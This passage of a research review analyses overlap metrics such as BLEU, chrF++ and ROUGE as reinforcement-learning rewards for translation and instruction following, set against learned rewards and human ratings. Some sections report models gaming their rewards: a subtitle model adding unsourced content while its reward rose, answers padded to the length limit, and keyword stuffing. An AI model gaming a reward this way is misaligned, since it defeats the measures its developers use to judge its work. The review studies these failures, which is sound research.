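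These results come from the best checkpoint of each run, and the choice of checkpoint can determine whether overlap rises or falls. When Garcia-Estrada and colleagues repeated the experiment with Spanish source sentences, chrF++ for Yoruba was 0.11 points above the starting model at the best checkpoint but 3.43 points below it at the last. In a longer run on English news, the Tibetan system's chrF++ eventually fell below 2. By then all 12 samples were earning nearly the same reward, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation of those rewards produced large updates.

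### Weak starting models and discriminating rewards

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues conclude that gains tend to be largest where the starting model is weakest and the reward discriminates best. Traditional Chinese fits the claim about weak starting models, but their figures as a whole do not. With the 1.3B model, the rank correlation between starting chrF++ and gain is +0.28, so languages with higher starting scores tended to gain slightly more. Excluding Traditional Chinese raises the correlation to +0.67. With the 600M model, the correlation is about −0.3, which is too weak to mean much with 13 languages.

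Starting chrF++ is also a poor way to compare languages. A single Chinese character often carries as much meaning as an English word, so Chinese translations have fewer long runs of matching characters, and good ones score lower. Comparing the two models on the same language avoids this problem. The 600M model started lower on all 13 languages but gained more on only five.

Swahili had the highest starting score and the third-largest gain. The researchers suggest that its discriminability of 0.945 made up for the strong start, but Polish had 0.949 and gained much less. Traditional Chinese and Tibetan, two of the researchers' main examples, had discriminability below the average of 0.926. Arabic had the highest discriminability but a small gain, which the researchers attribute partly to COMET-Kiwi's difficulty with Arabic word forms. On their own test, however, COMET-Kiwi ranked Arabic translations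 better than average.

The test may be too easy. Being able to tell a reference translation from nonsense is weak evidence that the reward can rank 12 samples from the same model, and the covariance condition applies to those samples. Many of them were probably bad, since the untuned 600M model's chrF++ for Basque was 30.0 at the temperature used in training, compared with 47.6 under beam search. A reward that only made the worst samples rarer could therefore raise overlap even for a language the model already translated well. But sampling also lowered the Arabic score, from 51.0 to 27.9, and tuning hardly helped there. The paper does not report how reward and chrF++ were related among the samples, which might have explained the difference.

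Traditional Chinese is a special case because NLLB-200 confuses it with Simplified Chinese and mixes the two scripts. An accurate translation in the wrong script matches fewer of the reference's characters, so part of the five-point gain may come from using the correct script more often.

### What readers noticed

Bilingual annotators compared the 600M model's translations before and after tuning, without knowing which was which. They did this for 50 sentences in each of four languages.

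| Target language | Gain in chrF++ | Preferred tuned | Preferred untuned | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | +3.94 | 68% | 8% | 24% |
| Bengali | +1.98 | 20% | 31% | 49% |
| Turkish | +0.91 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Polish | +0.41 | 35% | 41% | 24% |

The result for Traditional Chinese is clear, although only one person judged each language. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues take the results for the other three languages to mean that readers don't notice gains of less than about two points. That is possible, but the test used so few sentences that it could also have missed a modest preference in either direction.

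In Yoruba, SFT raised overlap but lowered estimated quality. After three epochs of SFT on reference translations, the 600M model's chrF++ rose by 1.56 points, while its COMET-22 score fell by 0.022. GRPO raised chrF++ by only 0.97 points, but it also raised COMET-22 by 0.004. SFT may have taught the model to reproduce fragments of the references even as its translations got worse. But COMET-22 may be unreliable here, since the related COMET-Kiwi was less accurate at ranking translations in Yoruba than in any other language except Tibetan, and no human ratings of the Yoruba output were collected.

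### Ratings from students and shoppers

The rewards for NLLB-200 drew on human ratings only indirectly. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) collected ratings specifically to adapt a general German-to-English system to TED talks. Sixteen university students rated 800 translations from 1 to 5, and 14 others compared the same translations in pairs, all without seeing a reference.

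The researchers trained reward models on these judgements and then used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward.

| Training | BLEU on TED talks |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.0 |
| Reward model fitted to human ratings | 28.1 |
| Reward model fitted to human pairwise choices | 27.8 |
| Reward model fitted to BLEU scores of the same 800 translations | 28.2 |
| Reward computed directly from the references | 32.5 |

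Rewards learned from human ratings therefore raised overlap almost as much as rewards learned from BLEU scores. But the reward model trained on human ratings was also trained on BLEU scores. It would have overfitted with only 800 rated translations, so the researchers added 90,000 translations labelled with their BLEU scores and drew about 80% of the training batches from them. The paper doesn't report a run with the BLEU-labelled data alone, which would show how much the ratings contributed.

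A second experiment used neither the reward model nor the BLEU labels. It raised the probability of the 800 translations according to their human ratings, and BLEU reached 27.5. Even this gain may not come from the ratings, because half of the 800 translations came from a system already trained on TED references. Making those translations more likely could raise BLEU regardless of how the students rated them.

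Kreutzer and colleagues had also chosen sentences in a way that made human ratings more likely to agree with overlap scores. They picked the 400 pairs of translations with the largest differences in chrF and the smallest differences in length. When one translation shares far more with the reference than the other, it is more likely to be the better one. Pairs of equally good translations in different words, for which ratings and overlap would disagree, were unlikely to be included. No one rated the tuned system's output, so the experiment shows that BLEU rose but not whether readers preferred the result.

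*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) reports that training on a larger set of ratings did not improve BLEU. The set contained 148,000 star ratings that eBay shoppers had given to Spanish translations of product titles. Half the titles had an average of five stars, and on a sample of 1,000 titles the shoppers' ratings did not correlate with those of bilingual annotators (−0.05). The shoppers may have been rating the product or its picture.

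Feedback from clicks worked better and raised BLEU. When a shopper searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the researchers rewarded translations according to the share of their words that appeared in the search query. This reward was itself a kind of overlap score, based on the few words the shopper had typed, so higher overlap with reference translations is less surprising than it would be with a reward based on opinions.

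### One model family and three rewards

In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) changed only the reward between training runs. They applied GRPO to Qwen2.5 base models without prior SFT, using 13,130 English-Chinese sentence pairs and no KL penalty. The lexical reward was BLEU, the semantic reward was COMET-Kiwi, and the mixed reward was their sum. Under all three rewards, the model also earned a point for putting its reasoning and translation in the required format.

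| Model and reward | English to Chinese: BLEU | COMET-Kiwi | XCOMET | Chinese to English: BLEU | COMET-Kiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, untuned | 15.9 | 52.1 | 67.1 | 14.3 | 64.9 | 76.8 |
| 3B, lexical | 33.7 | 60.6 | 65.7 | 21.5 | 66.3 | 81.7 |
| 3B, semantic | 24.3 | 69.8 | 76.9 | 18.4 | 70.3 | 86.0 |
| 3B, mixed | 36.3 | 65.1 | 72.1 | 22.5 | 68.8 | 84.1 |
| 7B, untuned | 31.1 | 63.4 | 69.8 | 18.2 | 68.3 | 85.0 |
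| 7B, lexical | 40.1 | 64.6 | 70.2 | 23.6 | 65.4 | 82.1 |
| 7B, semantic | 23.1 | 72.1 | 79.4 | 16.6 | 71.7 | 86.1 |
| 7B, mixed | 41.0 | 69.4 | 76.4 | 24.0 | 70.8 | 86.2 |

For the 7B model translating into Chinese, the lexical reward raised BLEU by nine points, while the semantic reward lowered it by eight.

The semantic reward had the opposite effect on the 3B model, raising its BLEU by more than eight points. As in the earlier example with invented numbers, the two models finished with similar scores, 24.3 and 23.1, and one rose while the other fell because their starting scores differed. The untuned 3B model probably also lost points by failing to give a clean translation, which any of the three rewards would correct.

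When the 7B model was trained on BLEU alone to translate into English, BLEU rose by five points but both neural scores fell by about three. The mixed reward raised all three scores for both models in both directions, and it produced slightly higher BLEU than training on BLEU alone in all four comparisons. One possible reason is that BLEU hardly distinguishes between candidates that share few word sequences with the reference, whereas an estimator still can, so adding it makes the training signal more informative.

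The balance may not carry over to other languages. On German to Chinese, which was not in the training data, the 7B model's BLEU was 37.0 with the lexical reward, 22.8 with the semantic reward and 21.4 with the mixed reward. The 21.4 may be unreliable, because the paper gives the mixed model identical COMET-Kiwi and XCOMET scores on two different language pairs, which suggests a copying error.

Feng and colleagues did not ask people to compare the translations. They did not use XCOMET in training, but, as with ALMA-R, it is too closely related to the training estimator to be an independent check. The results are therefore much stronger evidence of how the reward affects BLEU than of which translations readers would prefer.

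### Bringing overlap back into the reward

In *RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a team at the video site Bilibili added BLEU because its learned reward had become unreliable. The team had first trained a reward model to prefer GPT-4o's translations of video subtitles to Qwen2.5-7B's, then tuned Qwen on that reward with GRPO. Before tuning, the reward model picked the stronger translation 99.5% of the time. During tuning, Qwen learned to add content that was not in the source, and the reward kept rising while GPT-4o's ratings of the translations fell.

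Their remedy was to alternate between the two models. After each round of tuning, they retrained the reward model to tell strong translations from Qwen's latest ones. This helped, but GPT-4o's average score for the subtitles still slipped from 3.68 out of 4 in the second round to 3.53 in the third. Li and colleagues blamed the huge number of possible translations, which leaves a preference reward too little to hold on to. They therefore gave the reward model a second output that predicts BLEU, trained with the combined loss

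$$L = L_{\text{RM}} + \left|\hat{b} - b\right|$$

where $b$ is a translation's actual BLEU score and $\hat{b}$ the predicted one. They preferred a prediction to BLEU itself because references can be wrong or too narrow, and they expected a model trained on many noisy scores to be less sensitive to any one bad reference. The prediction also needs no reference during tuning.

They tested the addition on ordinary translation between English and Chinese. These are the results for English to Chinese:

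| Stage | Preference reward only: BLEU | COMET-Kiwi | With predicted BLEU: BLEU | COMET-Kiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.5 | 65.4 | 31.5 | 65.4 |
| First round | 33.3 | 69.6 | 34.8 | 69.1 |
| Second round | 31.7 | 70.8 | 38.6 | 69.7 |
| Third round | 30.1 | 71.9 | 39.4 | 72.6 |

With the preference reward alone, BLEU first rose and then fell below its starting level, while COMET-Kiwi kept improving. Overlap followed the same path in the earlier invented example as tuning grew stronger. Here, however, the reward model also changed between rounds, so longer training is not the only possible cause. In Chinese-to-English translation, BLEU also peaked in the first round but stayed above its starting level.

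Predicted BLEU reversed the decline, and the final COMET-Kiwi score was also slightly higher. For these language pairs, estimated quality could evidently rise without the wording moving further from the references. It is less certain whether predicted BLEU fixes the original instability, because that problem appeared on the subtitles, which had no human references for computing BLEU.

The tuning did not cover translation between English and German, and BLEU and COMET-Kiwi scores there both ended lower than the starting model's with either reward. In this case, the loss of overlap probably reflects worse translation.

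### Learning to edit a first draft

*PEGRL* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a mixed reward from the start and changed how the model explores. For each source sentence, the model writes eight drafts and then eight edited versions of each draft. The reward for an edited version is COMET-Kiwi plus an overlap score, which is chrF++ for Finnish and Turkish and BLEU for Chinese and English. The reward for a draft is the average reward of its edits. Edits of one draft differ less than independent translations do, so eight edits give a steadier estimate of the average reward that GRPO compares each edit against.

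Overlap and estimated quality both rose on the 2024 WMT test sets:

| Starting model and direction | Overlap score | COMET-Kiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, English to Finnish | 45.9 → 49.0 (chrF++) | 51.9 → 67.9 | 58.2 → 76.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, English to Turkish | 44.8 → 48.0 (chrF++) | 59.3 → 68.1 | 63.0 → 73.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, English to Chinese | 26.2 → 29.2 (BLEU) | 58.6 → 64.6 | 64.5 → 68.4 |
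| Qwen3-0.6B, Chinese to English | 15.0 → 16.3 (BLEU) | 63.9 → 66.7 | 75.6 → 78.3 |

One of the paper's training sentences, "She had a real fear of food waste", shows how chrF++ and COMET-Kiwi scores can rise together. An untuned model's Finnish translation contained "huuhtola", which is not a word, and scored 23 on chrF++ and 21 on COMET-Kiwi. After 105 training steps, one draft meant "She had a genuine concern about the loss of food". It did not copy the reference, but it scored 40 on chrF++ and 88 on COMET-Kiwi. When a model still makes basic errors, using real words in the right places brings its translation closer to almost any good reference.

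COMET-Kiwi may overstate the improvement. On Finnish, the tuned 8B model and an untuned 14B Qwen3 model both scored 49.0 on chrF++, but the tuned model scored 67.9 on COMET-Kiwi and the untuned model scored 60.4. The tuned model may translate better in ways that chrF++ misses, or it may have learned to produce output that scores well on COMET-Kiwi.

Shen and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro as judges, and both judges preferred the Shen group's models to models trained with MT-R1-Zero. The margin was clear for Finnish (540 sentences to 310 with Gemini as judge) and negligible for Chinese to English (459 to 453). The judges did not compare the tuned models with the untuned ones.

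### Google's overlap reward

Google has also used an overlap score, chrF, in training. According to its *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), the company tuned its Gemma 3 models for translation with SFT and then with reinforcement learning on five rewards. One was chrF, which Google doubled to put it on roughly the same scale as the others. Two more, MetricX and AutoMQM, find or grade translation errors without a reference. The fourth was a language model that marked phrases a native speaker would not use, and the fifth was a general-purpose reward model.

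The references for chrF were synthetic. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated 128 translations of each source text, and MetricX, a quality estimator, helped select the best one. A higher chrF reward therefore meant wording closer to that machine translation, but not necessarily closer to a human translator's.

Professional translators marked errors in the output for ten language pairs. The 27-billion-parameter TranslateGemma made clearly fewer or less serious errors than Gemma 3 in seven of them. The two models were about equal in the two pairs with German as the target, and TranslateGemma was worse from Japanese to English, mainly because it mistranslated names. The evaluation used MetricX, COMET-22 and these human judgements but no overlap score. The results therefore show that a model trained with an overlap reward can translate better, but do not show whether its overlap with human references rose.

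### Where the preferences came from

The experiments differ in how directly human judgement entered the reward, and in whether anyone checked the result with readers.

| Experiment | Source of the preference signal | Overlap in the reward | Human comparison with the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia-Estrada and colleagues | Estimator trained on human ratings, plus LaBSE | None | Four languages, one annotator each |
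| Kreutzer and colleagues, TED talks | Students' ratings of the translations | BLEU labels on extra training data | None |
| Feng and colleagues | Estimator trained on human ratings, in two of three versions | BLEU, in two of three versions | None |
| Li and colleagues | Stronger translations ranked above weaker ones | Predicted BLEU, in one version | None for English and Chinese test sets |
| Shen and colleagues | Estimator trained on human ratings | chrF++ or BLEU | None |
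| *TranslateGemma Technical Report* | Mainly estimators trained on human ratings | chrF against machine translations | Ten language pairs |

Traditional Chinese is the only case here in which measured overlap rose and a reader clearly preferred the tuned translations.

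## BLEU as the reward for instruction following

*BLEUBERI* provides the strongest evidence that an overlap score can track human preferences on open-ended requests. Chang and colleagues compared BLEU with people's votes, then trained models with BLEU as the reward. BLEU should be a worse guide to quality on these requests than on translation, because good headlines or travel plans can differ far more than good translations, which have to keep the meaning of their source.

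### Agreement with Chatbot Arena votes

Chang and colleagues sampled about 900 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, in each of which a user had chosen between two models' answers. They left out ties and very short or very long answers. The site has no reference answers, so they had other language models write some. They then counted how often the user had chosen the answer with the higher BLEU score.

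| Way of choosing the better answer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Always pick the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU with five reference answers | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 75.6% or 77.6% |

Even the latest version of the paper gives the larger reward model's agreement as 75.6% in its introduction and 77.6% in its results. With about 900 comparisons, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the order of the last three rows is uncertain. The average of BLEU and a reward model's score, with both put on the same scale, agreed with users more often than either did alone. BLEU therefore seems to measure something the reward models miss.

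In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for the world's population in 2000, once in Ukrainian and once in English. The answer the user preferred, like the reference answer, labelled the two languages and gave the figure of 6.1 billion. Its BLEU score was 0.18, against 0.10 for the other answer. This suggests that good answers have to share some words when a request calls for a particular fact or format.

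However, each of these comparisons used answers from two different models, whereas the reward in training has to rank several answers from the same model. That can be much harder, and ROUGE, for example, agreed only weakly with labellers on pairs of Reddit summaries from the same model.

### The author, length and number of reference answers

BLEU agreed with users more than 72% of the time when its single reference answer came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o. When the reference came from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small chat model, agreement was only 60.9%, which is worse than always picking the longer answer. A weak model probably makes more mistakes in its reference answers, and BLEU then favours answers that share them.

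The length of the reference answers also mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong model, but its reference answers gave only 69.5% agreement. They were 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Across the models that wrote reference answers, larger gaps in length went with lower agreement (correlation −0.78). Chang and colleagues suggest that longer texts contain more unmatched word sequences, which obscure the useful matches.

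BLEU's brevity penalty could also explain this result. Suppose two answers have the same precision, but one has 100 words and the other 150. Against a reference answer of 160 words, the longer one scores 1.7 times as high. Against one of 450 words, it scores 4.5 times as high. With a very long reference answer, BLEU therefore comes close to just picking the longer answer. With references of more ordinary length, BLEU does more than reward length, since neither the brevity penalty nor precision alone agreed well with users.

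Agreement rose as Chang and colleagues added reference answers, up to five. But the mix of models that wrote the answers also changed. Gemini and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the set of two, and Claude's answers were not added until the set of four, so some of the improvement may come from better or shorter reference answers. Five references beat the best single one by at most about two points.

Chang and colleagues scored 18,219 Chatbot Arena comparisons against reference answers written by Claude to compare types of task. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code. It did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where equivalent answers can have no text in common, such as "0.5" and "1/2".

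### Training on BLEU

For the training test, Chang and colleagues took 50,000 requests with reference answers from the SFT data for Tülu 3. They kept the 5,000 on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. GRPO then sampled eight answers to each request and rewarded them either with BLEU or with the 8-billion-parameter reward model. A model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the results on four sets of test requests. These are the averages:

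| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| SFT, one pass through the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

The Qwen models had no instruction tuning beforehand, while Llama had already been through SFT on the 50,000 examples.

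For Qwen2.5-7B, training with BLEU as the reward produced almost 90% of the improvement that training with the reward model did. The random reward did almost nothing for this model and made the smaller one worse, so GRPO alone does not explain the gains. However, SFT with as many steps as GRPO did better than BLEU on both Qwen models. The reference answers evidently contained enough information to improve the models, but using them to compute a BLEU reward worked no better than training the models to imitate them.

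The choice of requests mattered a lot. In a smaller run with 1,000 requests, the 7B model reached 45.3 when trained on the hardest ones as measured by BLEU, 40.7 on random ones and 33.4 on the easiest, slightly below its score before training. On hard requests, the original model often fails completely. Asked for headlines about bio-energy, it wrote a programming exercise about baskets of fruit, partly in Korean. BLEU gives such an output a low score against any sensible reference answer. Making these failures rarer should raise both overlap and approval, as with the weaker starting model in the earlier invented example.

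The BLEU reward did less well in a separate test. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 10,000 randomly chosen requests with reference answers by GPT-4o-mini. The average score on their five benchmarks rose from 11.6 to 31.6 with BLEU, but to 36.3 with SFT and 37.3 with a reward model. The scales differ from those in *BLEUBERI*, so only the ranking of the methods is comparable. Random selection may partly explain BLEU's weaker result, since Chang and colleagues also got much smaller gains from random requests.

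Chang and colleagues also varied the author of the reference answers, using the 1,000 hardest requests:

| Reference answers | Average score, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|
| Original Tülu 3 answers | 45.3 |
| Five per request, from Tülu 3 and four models | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

The strength of the model that wrote the reference answers mattered less here than in the comparison with votes. Llama 3.1 8B is far weaker than Claude, but its reference answers worked nearly as well. Gemini's were the exception, probably in part because of their length again. They averaged about 670 tokens, while the model in training could write at most 512, so it often could not avoid the brevity penalty.

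Across the five models, a reference author's agreement with users correlated at 0.34 with the trained model's score. Chang and colleagues call this moderately strong, but five points are very weak evidence.

### Human judgements and factual accuracy

Two of the paper's authors compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, without knowing which was which. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. The second judge preferred the reward-model-trained version in the remaining 47.5%, which may be more often than they preferred the BLEU-trained version, since the 52.5% includes ties. The results suggest that the two rewards work about equally well, although the judges agreed only moderately. They did not compare either version with the untrained model.

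The factuality test used VeriScore, which automatically extracts claims from an answer and checks them against web search results. Its combined score also depends on whether the answer contains enough supported claims.

| Test | Measure | SFT | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | Supported claims | 57.2% | 56.0% | 63.9% |
| | Combined score | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| LongFact | Supported claims | 82.6% | 81.6% | 84.9% |
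| | Combined score | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians | Supported claims | 48.4% | 45.0% | 49.4% |
| | Combined score | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

The BLEU-trained model had the highest share of supported claims on all three. On FreshQA, the model trained with the reward model wrote almost twice as much and made more claims, but a smaller share of them was supported. The SFT figures seem to come from the version trained for one pass, so they do not show whether BLEU would beat longer SFT on accuracy.

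VeriScore does not test whether an answer responds to the question, and it makes mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, it accepted the BLEU-trained model's claim that Kane Tanaka is the world's oldest living person, although she died in 2022. BLEU's advantage over the reward model is consistent across the three tests, but two of them used only 100 questions.

### ROUGE as a reward for long answers

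Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, found much less benefit from an overlap reward. They applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. The reference answers averaged 185 words and came from Reddit explanations, web documents and an older OpenAI model.

One reward was ROUGE-L and another was a general reward model. The third was PrefBERT, a small neural network that predicts a quality rating from the reference answer and the model's answer. Li and colleagues had trained it on about 19,000 answers rated from 1 to 5. GPT-4 then rated the tuned models on the full test set, and four of the study's authors rated the models' answers to 150 requests.

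| Training | GPT-4's rating (1–5) | Human rating (1–5) | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.59 | 3.27 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 3.37 | 3.20 | 182 |
| PrefBERT reward | 3.98 | 3.55 | 258 |
| General reward model | 3.99 | 2.52 | 710 |
| SFT on the reference answers | 2.59 | 2.07 | 146 |

The human ratings here are simple averages over the three datasets. The paper's own overall ratings do not fit its results by dataset. Its overall rating for PrefBERT is 3.36, which is lower than PrefBERT's rating on any of the three. Its overall rating for ROUGE-L is slightly higher than the starting model's, at 3.31 against 3.21, so the safest reading is that people saw no clear change from training on ROUGE-L.

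PrefBERT did better with the same reference answers, which suggests that word matching was part of the problem. But human raters scored answers from the model trained with the general reward model, which uses no reference answer, far below those from the model trained with ROUGE-L. The general reward model had learned to reward length, and within 60 training steps the model being trained was writing up to the limit of 1,024 tokens. GPT-4 rated those answers as highly as PrefBERT's, so a model judge can share a reward model's bias.

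The quality of the reference answers probably explains much of the difference from *BLEUBERI*. Imitating the references made the model much worse, which suggests its own answers were already better. Li and colleagues blame the casual and sometimes incorrect Reddit posts for SFT's shallow answers. The Qwen models in *BLEUBERI*, however, had not yet learned to answer requests reliably, and imitating the references helped them.

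Li and colleagues also suggest that ROUGE-L varied too little to guide training. An earlier draft of the study, Liang, Li and colleagues' *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, gives the example of a request to promote a petition in 66 words. A 688-word answer got a human rating of 1 and a ROUGE-L of 0.06, while a 58-word answer got a rating of 4 and a ROUGE-L of 0.08. But GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so if all the gaps in a group are small, they count as much as large ones would. Small gaps harm training only when they are mostly noise, so that the better answer often gets the lower score.

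### Using reference answers without counting words

In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared ROUGE with a model judge that reads the reference answer. They first trained two models with SFT on reference answers by DeepSeek-V3. Each model then wrote five answers to each of 60,000 requests, and the best and worst of the five became a pair for DPO. The table gives scores on AlpacaEval, which corrects for length, and Arena-Hard. In both benchmarks, a model judge compares the answers with GPT-4's.

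| How the pairs were chosen | Llama 3 8B: AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B: AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO, SFT only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |
| Judge without reference answers | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Judge with reference answers | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

Using ROUGE as the reward improved all four scores, even though both models had already been trained to imitate the same reference answers. Its gain was 60% to 70% of the reward model's on Arena-Hard, but only about an eighth on AlpacaEval. The judge with reference answers roughly matched the reward model. This judge was the model being trained, so it needed no human preference data. A reference answer can therefore contain much more useful information than ROUGE captures.

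The source of the reference answers affected the AlpacaEval score but barely changed the Arena-Hard score. When Shi and colleagues repeated the process for Llama with reference answers written by GPT-4o-mini, the score after both stages was 44.4 instead of 73.1 on AlpacaEval and 58.3 instead of 58.7 on Arena-Hard.

Another kind of reward measures how probable the reference answer is under the model. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding the logarithm of this probability matched SFT on mathematical proofs and general instructions. But the paper again measured success on these tasks by the probability of the reference answer, so the result does not show whether people would prefer the model's own answers.

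Developers can also reward an answer for being better than a reference answer instead of for resembling it. For requests without a checkable answer, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a reward model that estimates how likely a new answer is to beat a fixed reference. An answer can therefore earn a higher reward by improving on the reference, even in completely different words.

### Good content or a preferred style

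Another possible explanation for BLEU's success is that the reference answers already reflected earlier preference tuning. The references for the Chatbot Arena test all came from chat models, most of which had probably been through such tuning. If people like the layout and tone of these models' answers, overlap with them could predict votes even when it is a poor measure of content.

The training data are only a partial defence. Chang and colleagues report that people wrote 45.2% of the reference answers, but that figure is for the pool of 50,000, not the 5,000 they trained on. Around 60% of the human-written answers came from FLAN v2, a collection of older language tasks recast as instructions. No Robots and OpenAssistant, the two collections of conversational answers written by people, made up just 18% of the pool. GPT-4 wrote another 27% of the pool, and the benchmark judge was a later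 OpenAI model.

The mixed Tülu 3 answers beat every set written by a single model, so human-written answers evidently did not prevent BLEU from working. To test their effect directly, researchers could train one model on human-written answers and another on model-written answers to the same requests, matched for length, and have people compare the two models' responses.

Other evidence suggests that content matters as well as style. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct is also a tuned chat model with a familiar style, but its reference answers predicted votes worse than length did.

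Shi and colleagues also prompted 11 models to choose which of two answers was closer in meaning and style to a reference answer, usually one written by GPT-4o. Averaged over five datasets, the models' choices matched human judgments 77.7% of the time, compared with 73.7% when they judged quality without a reference. On one of the datasets, LLMBar, agreement rose by 1.2 points on ordinary comparisons and by 6.3 points on adversarial ones, where the worse answer is designed to look appealing. The gain on adversarial comparisons suggests that similarity to a reference captures more than polished style.

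*HREF* (2024) found that human-written answers improved judges' agreement with people by up to 3.2% and offered a different perspective from model-written answers.

Jiang and colleagues separated content from style more directly, with a reward for each. The content reward checks whether an answer contains keywords from the reference answer in a similar order. These keywords make up about 15% of the reference. The style reward uses small programs to check features such as length and formatting. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 31.1 on their benchmarks when trained with both rewards, compared with 23.8 when trained with BLEU. Removing the style reward lowered the average to 28.3, and removing the content reward lowered it to 18.1.

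The words that matter most are therefore a small part of the reference answer, and BLEU does not weight them more heavily than the rest. The reward also had to account for the order of the keywords. When Jiang and colleagues rewarded the share of keywords present in any order, the model padded its answers to include more of them, and the average dropped to 17.8.

Some of a tuned model's style comes from sources other than the reward. After training on BLEU, Qwen2.5-7B began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the reference answers contained the word. Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a tendency from pretraining. A new stock phrase after preference tuning is therefore weak evidence that the reward model scores it highly.

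Jiang and colleagues also measured BLEU for their own model, which was trained on keywords and style, and for a model trained with SFT on the same kind of reference answers. The SFT model scored higher on 1,000 requests from the training set. On 1,000 requests that neither model had seen, their own model, which also had the better benchmark results, scored slightly higher and was closer to the references in meaning. However, GPT-4o-mini wrote those references, so the comparison measures closeness to another model's answers and may not hold for answers written by people.
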